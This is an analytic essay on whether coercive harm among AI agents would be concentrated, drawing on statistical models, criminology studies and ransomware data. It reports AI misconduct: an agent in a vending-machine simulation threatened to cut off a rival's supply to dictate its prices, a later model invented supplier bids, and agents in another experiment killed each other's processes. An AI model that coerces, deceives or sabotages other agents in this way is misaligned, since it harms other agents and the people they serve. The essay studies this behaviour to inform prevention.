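# Whether harm from AI coercion would concentrate in a few aggressive agents

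## What would it mean for coercive harm to be concentrated?

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks for somebody, such as writing software, ordering supplies, setting prices and negotiating. As more people, firms and governments use them, agents that serve different parties meet more often. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that dealings between agents will outnumber those that involve people before anyone knows how to make them go well. Some agents may use threats to get their way. The harm could come mostly from a few unusually aggressive agents, or from ordinary agents that each make occasional threats. The best way to prevent it differs between the two cases.

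A simulated market has already produced one such threat. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which each agent manages a vending machine at the same location and can email its rivals. The agents are told to maximise profit relative to the others, because only the most profitable will stay in operation after a year. Andon Labs tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against two older Anthropic models. The Mythos agent made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. The *Claude Mythos Preview* system card (2026), Anthropic's safety report on the model, reports that neither older model did this. The money was imaginary and Anthropic later changed the model, so the episode doesn't show how often such threats occur. But the agent came up with the threat itself,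 since the instructions that Anthropic quotes don't mention threats.

### Coercion and its neighbours

Coercion means getting an agent to act by threatening or inflicting harm on it or on those it serves. The agent that makes the threat is the aggressor, and the agent that receives the threat is the victim, whether or not it gives in.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coercion from persuasion and deception by how each changes the target's decision. A persuader supplies arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. A deceiver supplies false premises. A coercer changes the consequences of the target's options. In later vending-machine tests, Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. This is deception and not coercion, because a supplier that cuts its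 price in response to an invented rival offer has a false belief about the market but hasn't been threatened with punishment.

A threat can work on an AI agent even if the agent can't suffer, because it can target the agent's task, the tools it needs or the performance records that other people read. Smith and colleagues built a test in which two assistants look for a meeting time on behalf of two team leads. One assistant can harm the other's team lead by filing a review that nobody can withdraw, or harm the other assistant itself by reporting it for misconduct to administrators who may suspend it.

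Hard bargaining is more difficult to separate from coercion, because a buyer who says "lower the price or I walk away" is also attaching a consequence to refusal. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* draws the line using a default option, roughly what each side would have done if it were pursuing its own interests. In trade, both sides end up better off than under the default, and a buyer who walks away only returns the seller to it. In extortion, one side threatens to leave the other worse off than under the default, for example by burning down their shop, unless it gets something, and it usually gains nothing by following through.

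Under this test, the vending-machine case looks like coercion, though this is arguable. A wholesaler that profits from its sales would normally keep selling, so a cut-off would leave the customer worse off than the default. But the agents in that simulation competed on relative profit, and cutting off a rival's stock might have helped the Mythos agent even if it had demanded nothing about prices. If so, the cut-off was arguably the default, and the Mythos agent was offering to keep supplying its rival if the rival met its demand. The essay concedes that the default is a vague notion. Anyone who counts coercive threats among AI agents will have to make similar judgments, and the count will depend partly on them.

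Force without a demand falls outside the definition. *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (Machine, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents were told to rewrite the same software in different programming languages, and none initially knew about the others. They killed one another's processes and locked one another out of accounts. Shutting down a rival's program removes the rival's choice, whereas a coercer needs the rival to choose and tries to make one option too damaging to take.

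### What victims lose

Coercion does harm when victims give things up and when aggressors carry out their threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* illustrates the difference with an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to herself of $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

If Bob pays, he loses $1,000 and Alice gains it. If he refuses and she presses the button, $10,500 is destroyed. Suppose that Bob gives in nine times out of ten and that Alice always presses the button after a refusal. Each threat then costs Bob an average of $900 in payments and $1,000 in destruction. The one refusal in ten costs him slightly more than the nine payments combined, so counting only payments or only destruction would miss about half of his losses.

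The $1,000 also understates his loss from paying. A victim that gives in shows other potential aggressors that threats against it work, and they may make demands too. Refusing can also lead to losses, even when the aggressor destroys nothing. In the scheduling test, the assistants failed to book a meeting in 44.7% of the runs in which one of them was instructed to coerce, and in none of the ordinary runs. A tighter limit on messages probably inflated the 44.7% figure.

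The harm from concessions and the harm from threats carried out need not come from the same aggressors. An aggressor that picks its victims well and makes modest, believable demands will win many concessions and rarely have to carry out its threats. A clumsier one will be refused more often and do more damage by following through. Some threats do almost no harm. A prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs a model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to bluffs, impossible threats or threats too small to matter. An agent could send such a model any number of bluffs without causing a loss. The number of threats an agent makes is therefore a poor measure of the harm it causes.

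### Targeting and hardening

There are two broad ways to prevent this harm. Targeting means focusing prevention on the agents judged most likely to coerce, for example by retraining them, limiting what they can do or shutting them out of a market. Hardening means making ordinary agents less vulnerable to threats or less rewarding to threaten. For example, a second supplier would have made the vending-machine agent less vulnerable to the rival it relied on for stock.

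A means of retaliation can also harden an agent. In the essay's example, Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. The damage to Bob for every dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40. Alice has much less reason to make the threat, but if she makes it anyway and carries it out, both lose more than before. Hardening can therefore make threats rarer while increasing the harm from those that are still made and carried out.

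The choice between targeting and hardening depends on concentration, which here means the share of all harm caused by the most harmful few per cent of perpetrators. Targeting those perpetrators can't directly remove more than that share. If the top 1% cause two thirds of the harm, identifying and completely stopping all of them would remove two thirds of it, and very few hardening measures could match that. If they cause a tenth of the harm, stopping them would remove only a tenth, which hardening could match by making every threat 10% less harmful. Real targeting achieves less than these figures because it misses some aggressors, and others may take the places of those it stops.

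### Measuring concentration

The standard way to show concentration is the Lorenz curve, which economists devised for wealth. To draw it for harm, we rank perpetrators from least to most harmful and plot, at each point in the ranking, the share of all harm caused by the perpetrators up to that point. If everyone causes the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more concentrated the harm, the further the curve falls below the diagonal and the more steeply it rises at the end. The share caused by the most harmful 1% is 100% minus the height of the curve at 99%. For example, if the least harmful 99% cause 78% of the harm, the top 1% cause 22%.

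Nobody can yet draw this curve for AI agents, because that would require a record of threats and losses across a large population of them. Smith and colleagues knew of no earlier study specifically about coercion between AI agents. But one can calculate the range of shapes the curve might take, given assumptions about how harm is distributed.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are common enough for a few cases to dominate the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which every perpetrator causes at least some minimum harm m, and the fraction that causes more than x is (m/x)^a. The index a sets how fast that fraction falls as x grows. Doubling x cuts the number of perpetrators above it to a quarter when a is 2, but only to nearly half when a is 1.1, so very large cases stay fairly common at the lower index.

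The share of the top fraction p follows in a few steps:

1. To belong to the top fraction p, a perpetrator must cause more harm than m × p^(−1/a). This comes from setting (m/x)^a equal to p and solving for x.
2. If a is above 1, the average harm among perpetrators above any threshold is a/(a−1) times that threshold. The average over everybody is a/(a−1) times m.
3. The average member of the top group therefore causes p^(−1/a) times as much harm as the average perpetrator.
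4. Since the group makes up a fraction p of all perpetrators, its share of the total is p × p^(−1/a), or p^(1−1/a).

| Pareto index a | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 37% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |

The share of the top 1% is very sensitive to the index a, tripling when a falls from 1.5 to 1.1. In real data, the estimate of a depends on a few extreme cases, which are the ones a short or patchy record is most likely to miss. At an index of 1 or below, the formula breaks down because the theoretical average is infinite. However many cases one collects, the next very large one can outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

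The top 1%'s share of harm also depends on which agents are counted. The table covers only perpetrators. If one agent in ten ever causes coercive harm, the top 1% of all agents are the top 10% of perpetrators, and at an index of 1.5 they cause 46% of the harm, compared with 22% for the top 1% of perpetrators. Including harmless agents can therefore double the apparent concentration without any change in the harm, so "the top 1%" is ambiguous unless the group is specified. "Agent" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one running copy, the trained model behind many copies, or the operator who deploys them.

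The Lorenz curve also doesn't show why the worst perpetrators do the most harm. Suppose 99 out of a hundred agents each make one threat that does one unit of harm. The last agent might make a thousand threats that do one unit each, or a single threat that does a thousand units. Either way, it accounts for about 91% of the harm and the curve is identical. But the two cases require different kinds of prevention. If the agent makes a thousand small threats, someone could notice the pattern and stop it after the first twenty. An agent that makes a single catastrophic threat may have done nothing wrong before, so preventing its harm would require knowing who has the means to do great damage, or making that damage harder to do.

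### How much of it could be luck?

Some agents will make more threats than others even if all of them are exactly alike. If 1,000 identical agents each make 0.2 threats on average over some period, and each threat arises independently of the rest, the number of threats per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for chance events that happen at a steady rate. About 819 agents would make no threats, 164 would make one, 16 would make two, and one would make three.

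So about 18% of the agents make all of the threats, and the top 5% make about 34% of them. The population has no hard core of aggressors, though an analyst who saw those figures might well conclude that it does. With only about 200 threats among 1,000 agents, most agents must make none, whatever they are like. Here too, the share depends on which agents are counted. Among the agents that make at least one threat, the top 5% make only about 10% of the total.

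Any claim that aggressive agents dominate has to show more concentration than this baseline. When threats are this rare, a 34% share for the top 5% of agents would not be evidence that some agents are more aggressive than others. The same share would be considerable evidence if agents averaged two threats each, because identical agents would then produce a top 5% share of only about 14%.

Propensity is the rate at which an agent would make threats in a given range of situations. There is some reason to expect lasting differences in propensity between AI agents. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic attributed Claude's threats against rivals in the vending simulation to particular kinds of training, and that the behaviour disappeared from a model that did not receive that training. The gamma-Poisson model can be used to estimate the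 size of such differences. It gives each agent a fixed propensity drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers. The agent then makes threats at random at that rate. The shape parameter k governs how much the agents differ. When k is very large, they have nearly the same propensity, and when k is small, most of them hardly ever make threats while a few make many.

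k can be estimated from the variance of the counts. If luck is the only source of variation, the variance equals the mean, μ. Under the gamma-Poisson model it is μ + μ²/k, and the extra μ²/k comes from lasting differences between agents. With a mean of 0.2 and a k of 0.5, the variance is 0.28 instead of 0.20. A gap this small would be clear in a sample of a thousand agents but could easily be mistaken for noise in a sample of a hundred.

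Short observation periods exaggerate concentration, because chance differences between agents have had little time to average out. The next table shows the share of threats made by the top 5% of all agents, first when the agents are identical and then when their propensity to threaten varies (k = 0.5).

| Average threats per agent in the period | Identical agents | Agents that differ (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
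| 0.2 | 34% | 48% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% |
| No limit | 5% | 28% |

The bottom row reflects the actual propensities in each population, with luck averaged out. In the population whose agents differ in propensity, the most aggressive 5% make 28% of threats in the long run, but someone who watches for only a short time sees 48%.

That error matters for targeting. In the short period, the 5% of agents with the worst records make 48% of the threats. If nobody intervenes, under the model those same agents will make about 17% of the threats in the next period of the same length, because some of them are aggressive and others made many threats by chance. If all agents were identical, the share would fall from 34% to 5%, and past records would have no predictive value. Heavy-tailed harm makes the error worse. If every agent makes exactly one threat and the damage follows a Pareto distribution with an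 index of 1.5, the top 1% of agents cause 22% of the harm, even if all agents were equally likely to cause the worst of it.

The gamma-Poisson model also has a weakness. It attributes differences between agents to fixed differences in propensity, but agents that begin alike can produce exactly the same counts if an aggressor is more likely to try again after a victim gives in. The counts alone therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. This problem is very hard to resolve with people, but an experimenter can restore a copy of an AI agent to its starting state and run it through the same situations many times. If some agents consistently make more threats than others from a fresh start, the difference was there from the beginning. If the gap appears only after an agent has had a few threats succeed, much of the remedy lies in changing how victims respond.

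## How concentrated is human offending?

Nobody has data on AI agents comparable to what criminologists have on people. For more than fifty years, criminologists have counted each person's offences in large populations, mostly using police and court records, and they keep finding that a small group accounts for much of the recorded crime. The group's apparent size depends heavily on whom they count.

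### The main studies

The best-known figures come from Philadelphia. In *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin studied the boys born in 1945 who lived in the city from their tenth to their eighteenth birthdays. They counted how often the police had recorded each boy for an offence, whether or not an arrest followed. Of the 9,945 boys, 3,475 had at least one such police contact, according to Wolfgang, Figlio and Tracy (1982), in *The 1945 and 1958 Birth Cohorts*. The 627 boys with five or more contacts made up 6% of the cohort and committed 52% of its 10,214 recorded offences. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1984), in *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort II*, repeated the study with 13,160 boys born in 1958 and found that the 7.5% with five or more contacts committed 61% of the offences.

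Chance alone would not produce such figures. If every boy in the 1945 cohort had been equally likely to offend and come to police notice, about 40 would have had five or more contacts, and the top 6% would have had about 21% of all contacts.

The largest study, *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013), covers nearly everyone born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980, about 2.4 million people. It used national registers to count each person's convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004. Violent crime included unlawful threats and unlawful coercion, the closest legal equivalents of the threats AI agents might make, but the paper has no separate figures for these. Of the population, 3.9% had at least one conviction for violent crime, and the 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63.2% of all such convictions. That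 group contained 24,342 people, compared with about 350 if convictions had been spread at random.

The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development is far smaller, but its researchers also interviewed the participants. It began in 1961 with 411 boys aged eight or nine from a working-class part of South London. Farrington, Piquero and Jennings report in *Offending from Childhood to Late Middle Age* (2013) that 42% of the boys had been convicted by age 56, and that 7% of them accounted for half of all the convictions.

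| Study | What it counts | Most active group, as a share of everyone | The same group, as a share of offenders | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, born 1945 | Police contacts before 18 | 6% | 18% | 52% |
| Philadelphia, born 1958 | Police contacts before 18 | 7.5% | 23% | 61% |
| Sweden, born 1958–80 | Violent convictions | 1% | 26% | 63% |
| South London | Convictions to age 56 | 7% | 17% | about 50% |

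### Everyone, or offenders only?

In the Swedish data, the share of violent crime convictions held by the top 1% depends on whether that means 1% of the population or 1% of offenders. The top 1% of the population have 63% of the convictions, but because 96% of the population have none, this group makes up the top 26% of offenders. The top 1% of offenders, about 930 people with at least 17 convictions each, have only 9%.

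The top 1% of perpetrators have a 9% share, which gives a Pareto index of about 2.1. Mistaking the 63% figure for their share would give an index of about 1.1 and make the tail look extremely heavy.

The same gap appears across many studies in *Compared to what?* (Eck, Lee and colleagues, 2017), which brings together systematic reviews of how crime is distributed, including one of offenders. In 15 studies of general populations, the most active 10% of people committed about 66% of the crime on average. In 27 studies that counted only offenders, the most active 10% committed about 41% on average. These averages are rough because they come from fitting a single type of curve to studies that differ in age, sex, country and kind of record.

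Some figures exclude first offences as well as people who never offend. In a UK government study of people whose first proven offence was in 2001, 5% committed almost half of the group's further proven offences. Excluding first offences removes everything that one-time offenders did but very little of what chronic offenders did. In the Swedish data, excluding everyone's first conviction raises the share of the persistent 1% from 63% to 88%.

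The choice of unit can have as large an effect. Eck and colleagues found that the worst 10% of addresses in Cincinnati had 80% of the crime, while the worst 10% of neighbourhoods had 38%. Nearly all of this difference came from the many addresses with no crime. When they excluded those, the figure for addresses also fell to 38%.

A group's share of offences also overstates how many offences anyone could prevent by stopping its members only once their offences have identified them. Falk and colleagues calculate that ending every violent career at the third conviction would have prevented 53% of violent convictions. But that figure includes all the convictions of people with four or more, even their first three, which would have happened anyway. Without those first three, the figure from their data is 32%.

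### Crimes that never reach the records

Police and court records miss most crime. Interviewers asked the London men at four stages of their lives about eight common types of offence, including shoplifting, assault and vandalism. Of the men, 93% admitted to at least one, but only 29% had been convicted of any of these offences in the same periods. They reported about 39 offences for every conviction. In *Cohort Profile*, Farrington, Jolliffe and Coid (2021) put the chance of a conviction at 28% for burglary and for vehicle theft, but at 1% for fraud and for theft from work.

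Conviction records therefore make offenders look much rarer than they are. It is less clear whether they also exaggerate how concentrated offending is among offenders. When one offence in 39 leads to a conviction, luck strongly affects who ends up with three convictions and who with none, which makes offending look more concentrated. The police may also keep a closer watch on people they already know. But some of the most active offenders may be good at avoiding detection, in which case the records would understate the concentration. Eck and colleagues made a related comparison for places and found no statistically significant difference in concentration between police data and victim surveys, which include unreported crimes. This is reassuring about police data on places, but victim surveys can't easily provide the same check for offenders, because victims often don't know who the offender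 was.

The known cases of AI agents making threats are only those that somebody noticed and published, so they can miss incidents just as convictions do. The missed threats should be easier to count than missed human offences, because an operator can log every message its agents send, and a researcher could count the threats in that log without relying on the agents' own accounts.

### Counting harm instead of offences

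Counting offences gives murder and shoplifting equal weight. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman has argued that prevention should focus on the "power few", the small fraction of offenders, victims or places that account for the most harm. To find them, researchers have to weight each offence by its seriousness, for example by the length of the prison sentence it usually brings.

It isn't clear whether the most frequent offenders are responsible for a larger share of serious harm than of offences overall. In the 1945 Philadelphia cohort, the boys with five or more police contacts committed 52% of all offences, but 71% of the homicides and 82% of the robberies. In the 1958 cohort, the equivalent group committed 61% of all offences, 61% of the homicides and 73% of the robberies. In Sweden, the persistent 1% had 63% of all violent convictions and 59.5% of the convictions for aggravated violence.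 Tracy and colleagues found only a slight tendency for offences to become more severe as a boy's record grew, except that injuries in the 1945 cohort became markedly worse over the first ten offences.

All of these figures rank people by how often they offended. If we ranked them by harm instead, a man with a single murder conviction would move ahead of a habitual shoplifter. The top group's share of the harm would be at least as large, and probably larger, so harm is at least as concentrated as these figures suggest. But some of the people who would join the top group have no earlier record, so watching repeat offenders would miss them.

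### Offenders, victims and places

Crime is about as concentrated among victims and places as it is among offenders. The table shows the shares that Eck and colleagues report for the top 10% of each.

| | Share of crime, counting everyone or everywhere | Share of crime, counting only those involved |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 66% | 41% |
| Victims | 74% | 35% |
| Places | 64% | 42% |

The differences between the rows are within the margin of error. More recent work on places also shows that crime is highly concentrated. *Crime concentrations at micro places*, a review of 47 papers by Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues, found that half of all crime typically occurred on about 4.5% of streets.

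Eck and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the similarity. It may be a coincidence that will disappear as more studies come out. The same offenders may keep attacking the same victims at the same places. Or similar feedback processes may be at work in all three cases, even if the people and places involved mostly differ.

They also point out that concentration is common well outside crime. About 1% of Chicago's police officers accounted for almost a third of the misconduct lawsuits that the city settled over six years, and 1% of US power plants emit a third of the industry's carbon. They recommend assuming concentration until data show otherwise, though they know of no study showing that it is more common than its absence.

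This is a reason to expect some concentration in AI coercion, but a weak guide to its cause. Concentration can arise without differences in temperament. Some power plants, for example, emit more than others because they are bigger or burn dirtier fuel. Concentration among offenders also doesn't by itself favour targeting them. If a few victims suffer as large a share of the harm as a few aggressors cause, protecting those victims could prevent as much harm as restraining those aggressors. Eck and colleagues therefore advise choosing between offenders, victims and places based on where there are good data and effective interventions.

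### Why a few people offend so often

One explanation is that some people are lastingly more inclined to offend than others. The most influential version, from Moffitt (1993), divides offenders into two types. A small group behaves antisocially from early childhood through adulthood, because early neurological problems combine with a difficult upbringing. A much larger group offends only in adolescence. These teenagers are physically mature but lack adult freedoms, so they copy the persistent offenders and stop once adult life offers them better options. The theory explains how crime can peak sharply in the late teens while a few people go on offending for decades.

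Moffitt also argued that police records begin too late to separate the two types, since antisocial behaviour rises steeply from age 7 to 17 and many people offend long before their first arrest. The London interviews support this. For the eight common offences, the average age at first offence was about 10 by the men's own accounts and 19 by their convictions. Harsh discipline, poor supervision, a convicted father and conflict between parents were the strongest childhood predictors of a criminal career lasting at least 20 years.

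Robert Sampson and John Laub disagree with explanations that rest on childhood. They followed up the men from a classic study of delinquent boys in Boston to age 70 and concluded, according to Harvard Magazine, that environmental factors predict long-term behaviour better than childhood risk factors do. Moffitt's division into two types is also open to question, because Farrington, Piquero and Jennings found that five groups best described the London men's careers. Some of these men were first convicted at 21 or later, which fits neither type, although about a third of these late starters admitted to delinquency before that age.

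A different explanation is that offending itself leads to more offending. A conviction can cost someone a job, prison introduces people to other offenders, and a robber who gets away with the money learns that robbery is profitable. The Swedish data seem at first to support this. Courts reconvicted 44% of people after a first violent conviction, 59% after a second, 68% after a third and about 90% after an eleventh.

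But the rate would rise even if nobody's risk of reconviction changed. Suppose that, of 100 people with a first conviction, 80 have a 30% chance of reconviction after each conviction and 20 have a 90% chance. The reconviction rate is then 42% after the first conviction, 56% after the second, 72% after the third and 82% after the fourth. It rises because low-risk people drop out of the calculation sooner, so high-risk people make up a growing share of those who remain. The Swedish pattern is therefore compatible with lasting differences between people, with offending that makes further offending more likely, or with both.

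People also differ in their opportunities. A crime needs an offender, a target and a place, so someone who passes unlocked cars every night will probably steal from more cars than an equally dishonest person who doesn't. If people keep the same job, friends and neighbourhood for years, differences in opportunity can look like differences in temperament in the records.

### Do the same causes exist in AI agents?

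Opportunity is the easiest of these causes to apply to AI, because it requires no assumptions about psychology. An agent that controls other agents' supplies has more chances to threaten them than one that books restaurants. Even if every agent had the same propensity to coerce, a few in powerful positions could do most of the harm.

The nearest counterpart to temperament in an AI model is its training, and Anthropic traced the threats in its vending simulation to training. Unlike people, who differ in temperament, copies of a model all start out with the same one. Lasting differences between copies would have to come from their instructions, tools or memories.

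An agent could also learn from success, as a robber does, if it remembers that an earlier threat worked. Erasing its memory would undo what it learned. But if developers trained a model on the results of its copies' work, one copy's successful threats could make all later copies more aggressive.

Ageing has no obvious counterpart in AI models. The convicted London men were first convicted at 19.5 on average and last convicted at 32.1, and much of the fall in crime after adolescence happens without anyone intervening. A model's propensity to coerce in a given situation stays the same until somebody retrains it, changes its instructions or withdraws it.

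Time also limits how much violence one person can commit, since a robber can only be in one place at once. The most frequently convicted person in the Swedish study had 80 violent convictions, about 0.03% of the total. An operator can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so harm from AI agents could be far more concentrated than human violence if we count models or operators instead of copies, though nobody has measured whether it is.

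Punishment prevents crime partly by locking people up and partly by making them afraid of the consequences. Falk and colleagues point out that some of the people with one or two convictions may have been serving long sentences, so their records may understate how often they would otherwise have offended. Shutting down one copy of a model does not stop the other copies. The prospect of a shutdown deters an agent only if the agent considers it when choosing what to do. Fines or lawsuits might deter its operator instead.

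Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks more generally whether theories of human crime will explain the behaviour of AI agents. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is one reason to expect recognisably human behaviour from them. But developers are increasingly training models on text that other models produced. Campedelli illustrates mathematically how repeating this process without enough human data would move the models' behaviour away from ours, but doesn't measure how far it has already moved.

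Campedelli also considers two theories of how people learn crime. Differential association theory holds that they learn it from the people close to them, and social learning theory adds the effects of reward and imitation. Campedelli hypothesizes that AI agents may lack the guilt and empathy that restrain people when crime is rewarding, and that they might imitate one another much faster and on a larger scale than people do. Even for humans, the evidence that people learn crime by imitation is weaker than the evidence for the influence of associates.

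The concentration of harm may also depend on how agents come to cause it. Campedelli separates agents that people deliberately design for illegal ends from agents that start out harmless and develop harmful behaviour by interacting. If most coercion came from deliberate design, a few operators could be responsible for most of it, much as a few people account for most violent convictions. Coercion that emerged from interaction could involve a great many ordinary agents. Coercion that began with a few malicious agents could also spread widely if ordinary agents saw their threats succeed and quickly copied them.

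## Do ransomware and threats between states show the same pattern?

Ransomware attacks and military ultimatums are coercion because they depend on the victim giving in, unlike burglary and most of the other crimes in those studies. There are also records of who carries out these attacks and who issues these ultimatums.

### How ransomware groups divide the work

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files. The attackers demand money to unlock them and often also threaten to publish stolen data. Developers usually lease the software to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins and share the profits, an arrangement known as ransomware as a service. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes one such group, LockBit, which has been active since about 2019 and reportedly had the world's most widely used ransomware in 2022.

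Gray, Manatova and colleagues reconstructed LockBit's methods in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, using a database that an intruder stole from the group and published in May 2025. LockBit advertised a joining fee of $777 for affiliates. An affiliate used LockBit's website to build a version of the ransomware for a particular victim, broke in, and negotiated the ransom in an online chat. The victim paid the affiliate, who passed about 20% to LockBit's administrator. Only the administrator could supply the tool that unlocked the files, so affiliates had a strong reason to pay the commission.

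### A few brands take most of the money

The best official figures come from reports that financial institutions file with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) covers 4,194 incidents and 267 variants, or named versions of the software. Victims paid about $1.5 billion in attacks that used the ten variants with the highest payment totals. That is 71% of FinCEN's stated total of $2.1 billion, or 61% of the nearly $2.5 billion that its yearly figures add up to. Payments linked to two variants, ALPHV and LockBit, came to about $650 million combined.

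Under the Pareto model, that share for the top ten variants implies an index between 1.1 and 1.2. This tail is much heavier than the one for Swedish violent offenders, whose index was about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the Swedish study counted people and convictions, while FinCEN counts variants and money, including some attempted payments.

The money is also more concentrated than the attacks. The ten most frequently reported variants accounted for 47% of incidents. Hive took $96 million from 77 incidents, about 19 times as much per incident as Phobos, which took $13 million from 202.

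More recent figures come from companies that sell protection against these attacks and so benefit when the attacks look serious. Check Point, one such company, counts the victims that groups name on their "leak sites", where they publish stolen data. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*, the ten most active groups named 71% of these victims in the first quarter of 2025, 63% in the second and 56% in the third. By then, 47 of the 85 leak sites had named fewer than ten victims each.

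Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks and belongs to the software company Veeam, also finds a fragmented market. Veeam's *Adverse Cyber Extortion Outcomes Happen More Often Than Victims Are Told* puts the four largest named groups at 33% of the market in the second quarter of 2026: ShinyHunters had 12%, Akira 9%, The Gentlemen 8% and DragonForce 4%. "Lone wolves", who work without a brand, had another 17%. These figures are counts of victims or cases, so they don't show whether ransom money has also become less concentrated.

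### Counting affiliates instead of brands

One ransomware brand can cover many attackers. The UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* identified 194 affiliates who had used LockBit's services by February 2024. Of these, 148 had built attacks, 119 had negotiated with victims, and only 80 seemed to have received a ransom. FinCEN counts them all as one variant, which took $252 million. If the 80 had shared that sum equally, each would have accounted for less than 0.2% of all the payments in FinCEN's data. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two sources cover different periods and places.

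But affiliates' earnings are very unequal. In the database that Gray and colleagues studied, which covers a little over four months, only 10 of 75 registered users received any ransom. A single payment of about $2.1 million made up 86% of the $2.46 million total, and the other 17 payments averaged about $21,000. The researchers nearly missed the largest payment because the leaked record ends before that negotiation finished. They found it by searching Bitcoin transactions for one that matched the date and the commission. Without it, the operation would have seemed to earn about $360,000.

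So a few brands dominate the market, and a few affiliates dominate at least one brand. Affiliates move between brands and no public count tracks them, so we can't combine these figures to rank all attackers. We don't know what share of ransomware harm the worst 1% of individual attackers cause.

### What happened after the police removed LockBit

US authorities disrupted ALPHV in December 2023. In an international operation in February 2024, police seized 34 of LockBit's servers and about 1,000 decryption keys, and arrested two affiliates. In May, governments identified LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him.

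LockBit itself shrank. The National Crime Agency counted 69 active affiliates after February, and Security Affairs' *LockBit ransomware admin identified* reports the agency's estimate that LockBit's UK attacks had fallen by 73%. The agency was assessing an operation it had led, but the leaked database also suggests that the group had become much weaker.

Gray and colleagues overstate the decline. They calculate that the share of attacks ending in payment fell from 54% to 11.5%, but they got the first figure by counting the 148 affiliates who built attacks as 148 attacks. The agency counted more than 7,000 attacks, according to Computer Weekly. Comparing affiliates is safer. Before the operation, 80 of 194 had earned a ransom, and afterwards 10 of 75 did. Even this comparison exaggerates the decline, because the earlier affiliates had much longer to find a victim who would pay.

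Other attackers soon made up for most of the missing attacks. In FinCEN's data, incidents fell by only 2% between 2023 and 2024, from 1,512 to 1,476. Total payments fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million. The median payment fell by only 11%, which suggests that much of the drop in the total came from fewer very large payments. Police action may have caused some of the drop, but 2023 was a record year, and payments in 2024 were still higher than in 2022, when they were about $620 million.

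RansomHub replaced LockBit as the dominant service, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025*. RansomHub abruptly stopped operating in April 2025, and another group, Qilin, then gained ground. Check Point Research counted 45 new groups in the first nine months of 2025 and concludes that police action has had limited long-term effect. Coveware, by contrast, argues that ransomware as a service has not recovered from the disruption. It also says that some developers further damaged trust in the arrangement by cheating their affiliates.

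Both can be right, since the police seem to have damaged the large brands without stopping the people who worked for them. The next police operation may be harder, because an attacker who works alone has no administrator whose servers the police can seize.

### More victims refuse to pay

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 79% of ransomware victims paid in 2022 but only 29% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Among Coveware's clients, the share who paid had already fallen to 28% by early 2024, and Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* reports 19% for the second quarter of 2026. Chainalysis and Coveware both find a fall, but its size is uncertain because their figures for 2024 differ widely.

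Refusing to pay hasn't yet led to fewer attacks. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis had traced $820 million in payments for the year. Chainalysis expects the total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would match the revised total for 2024.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
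|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents (FinCEN) | 1,206 | 1,512 | 1,476 | – |
| Payments (FinCEN) | about $620m | about $1.1bn | $734m | – |
| Payments (Chainalysis) | – | – | $892m | $820m so far |
| Victims who paid (Chainalysis) | 79% | 72% | 64% | 29% |
| Victims who paid (Coveware, average of quarters) | – | – | 30% | 24% |

If Chainalysis's payment rates apply to the attacks it counted, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024. But the median payment more than quadrupled, to nearly $60,000, which kept total payments roughly level. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes attackers adapting in different ways, with some groups spending more to attack large companies while Akira attacks many medium-sized ones. Akira generally demands less money and gets paid more often than average.

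Payment data also leave out what victims lose by refusing, such as files they can't recover and private data attackers publish. Those losses may well have grown, since there were more attacks and fewer payments, but none of these datasets measures them. Paying doesn't guarantee safety either. FinCEN found that some attackers made larger demands after the first payment.

The effects of resistance are hard to separate from those of police action. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, Chainalysis credits the fall in payment rates partly to better responses by victims and closer regulatory scrutiny, but also mentions action against ransomware operators. The police can make refusal easier, for instance by giving victims the decryption keys they seize. Total payments might have been much higher without either kind of prevention, but we can't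 tell from the data by how much.

### Threats between states

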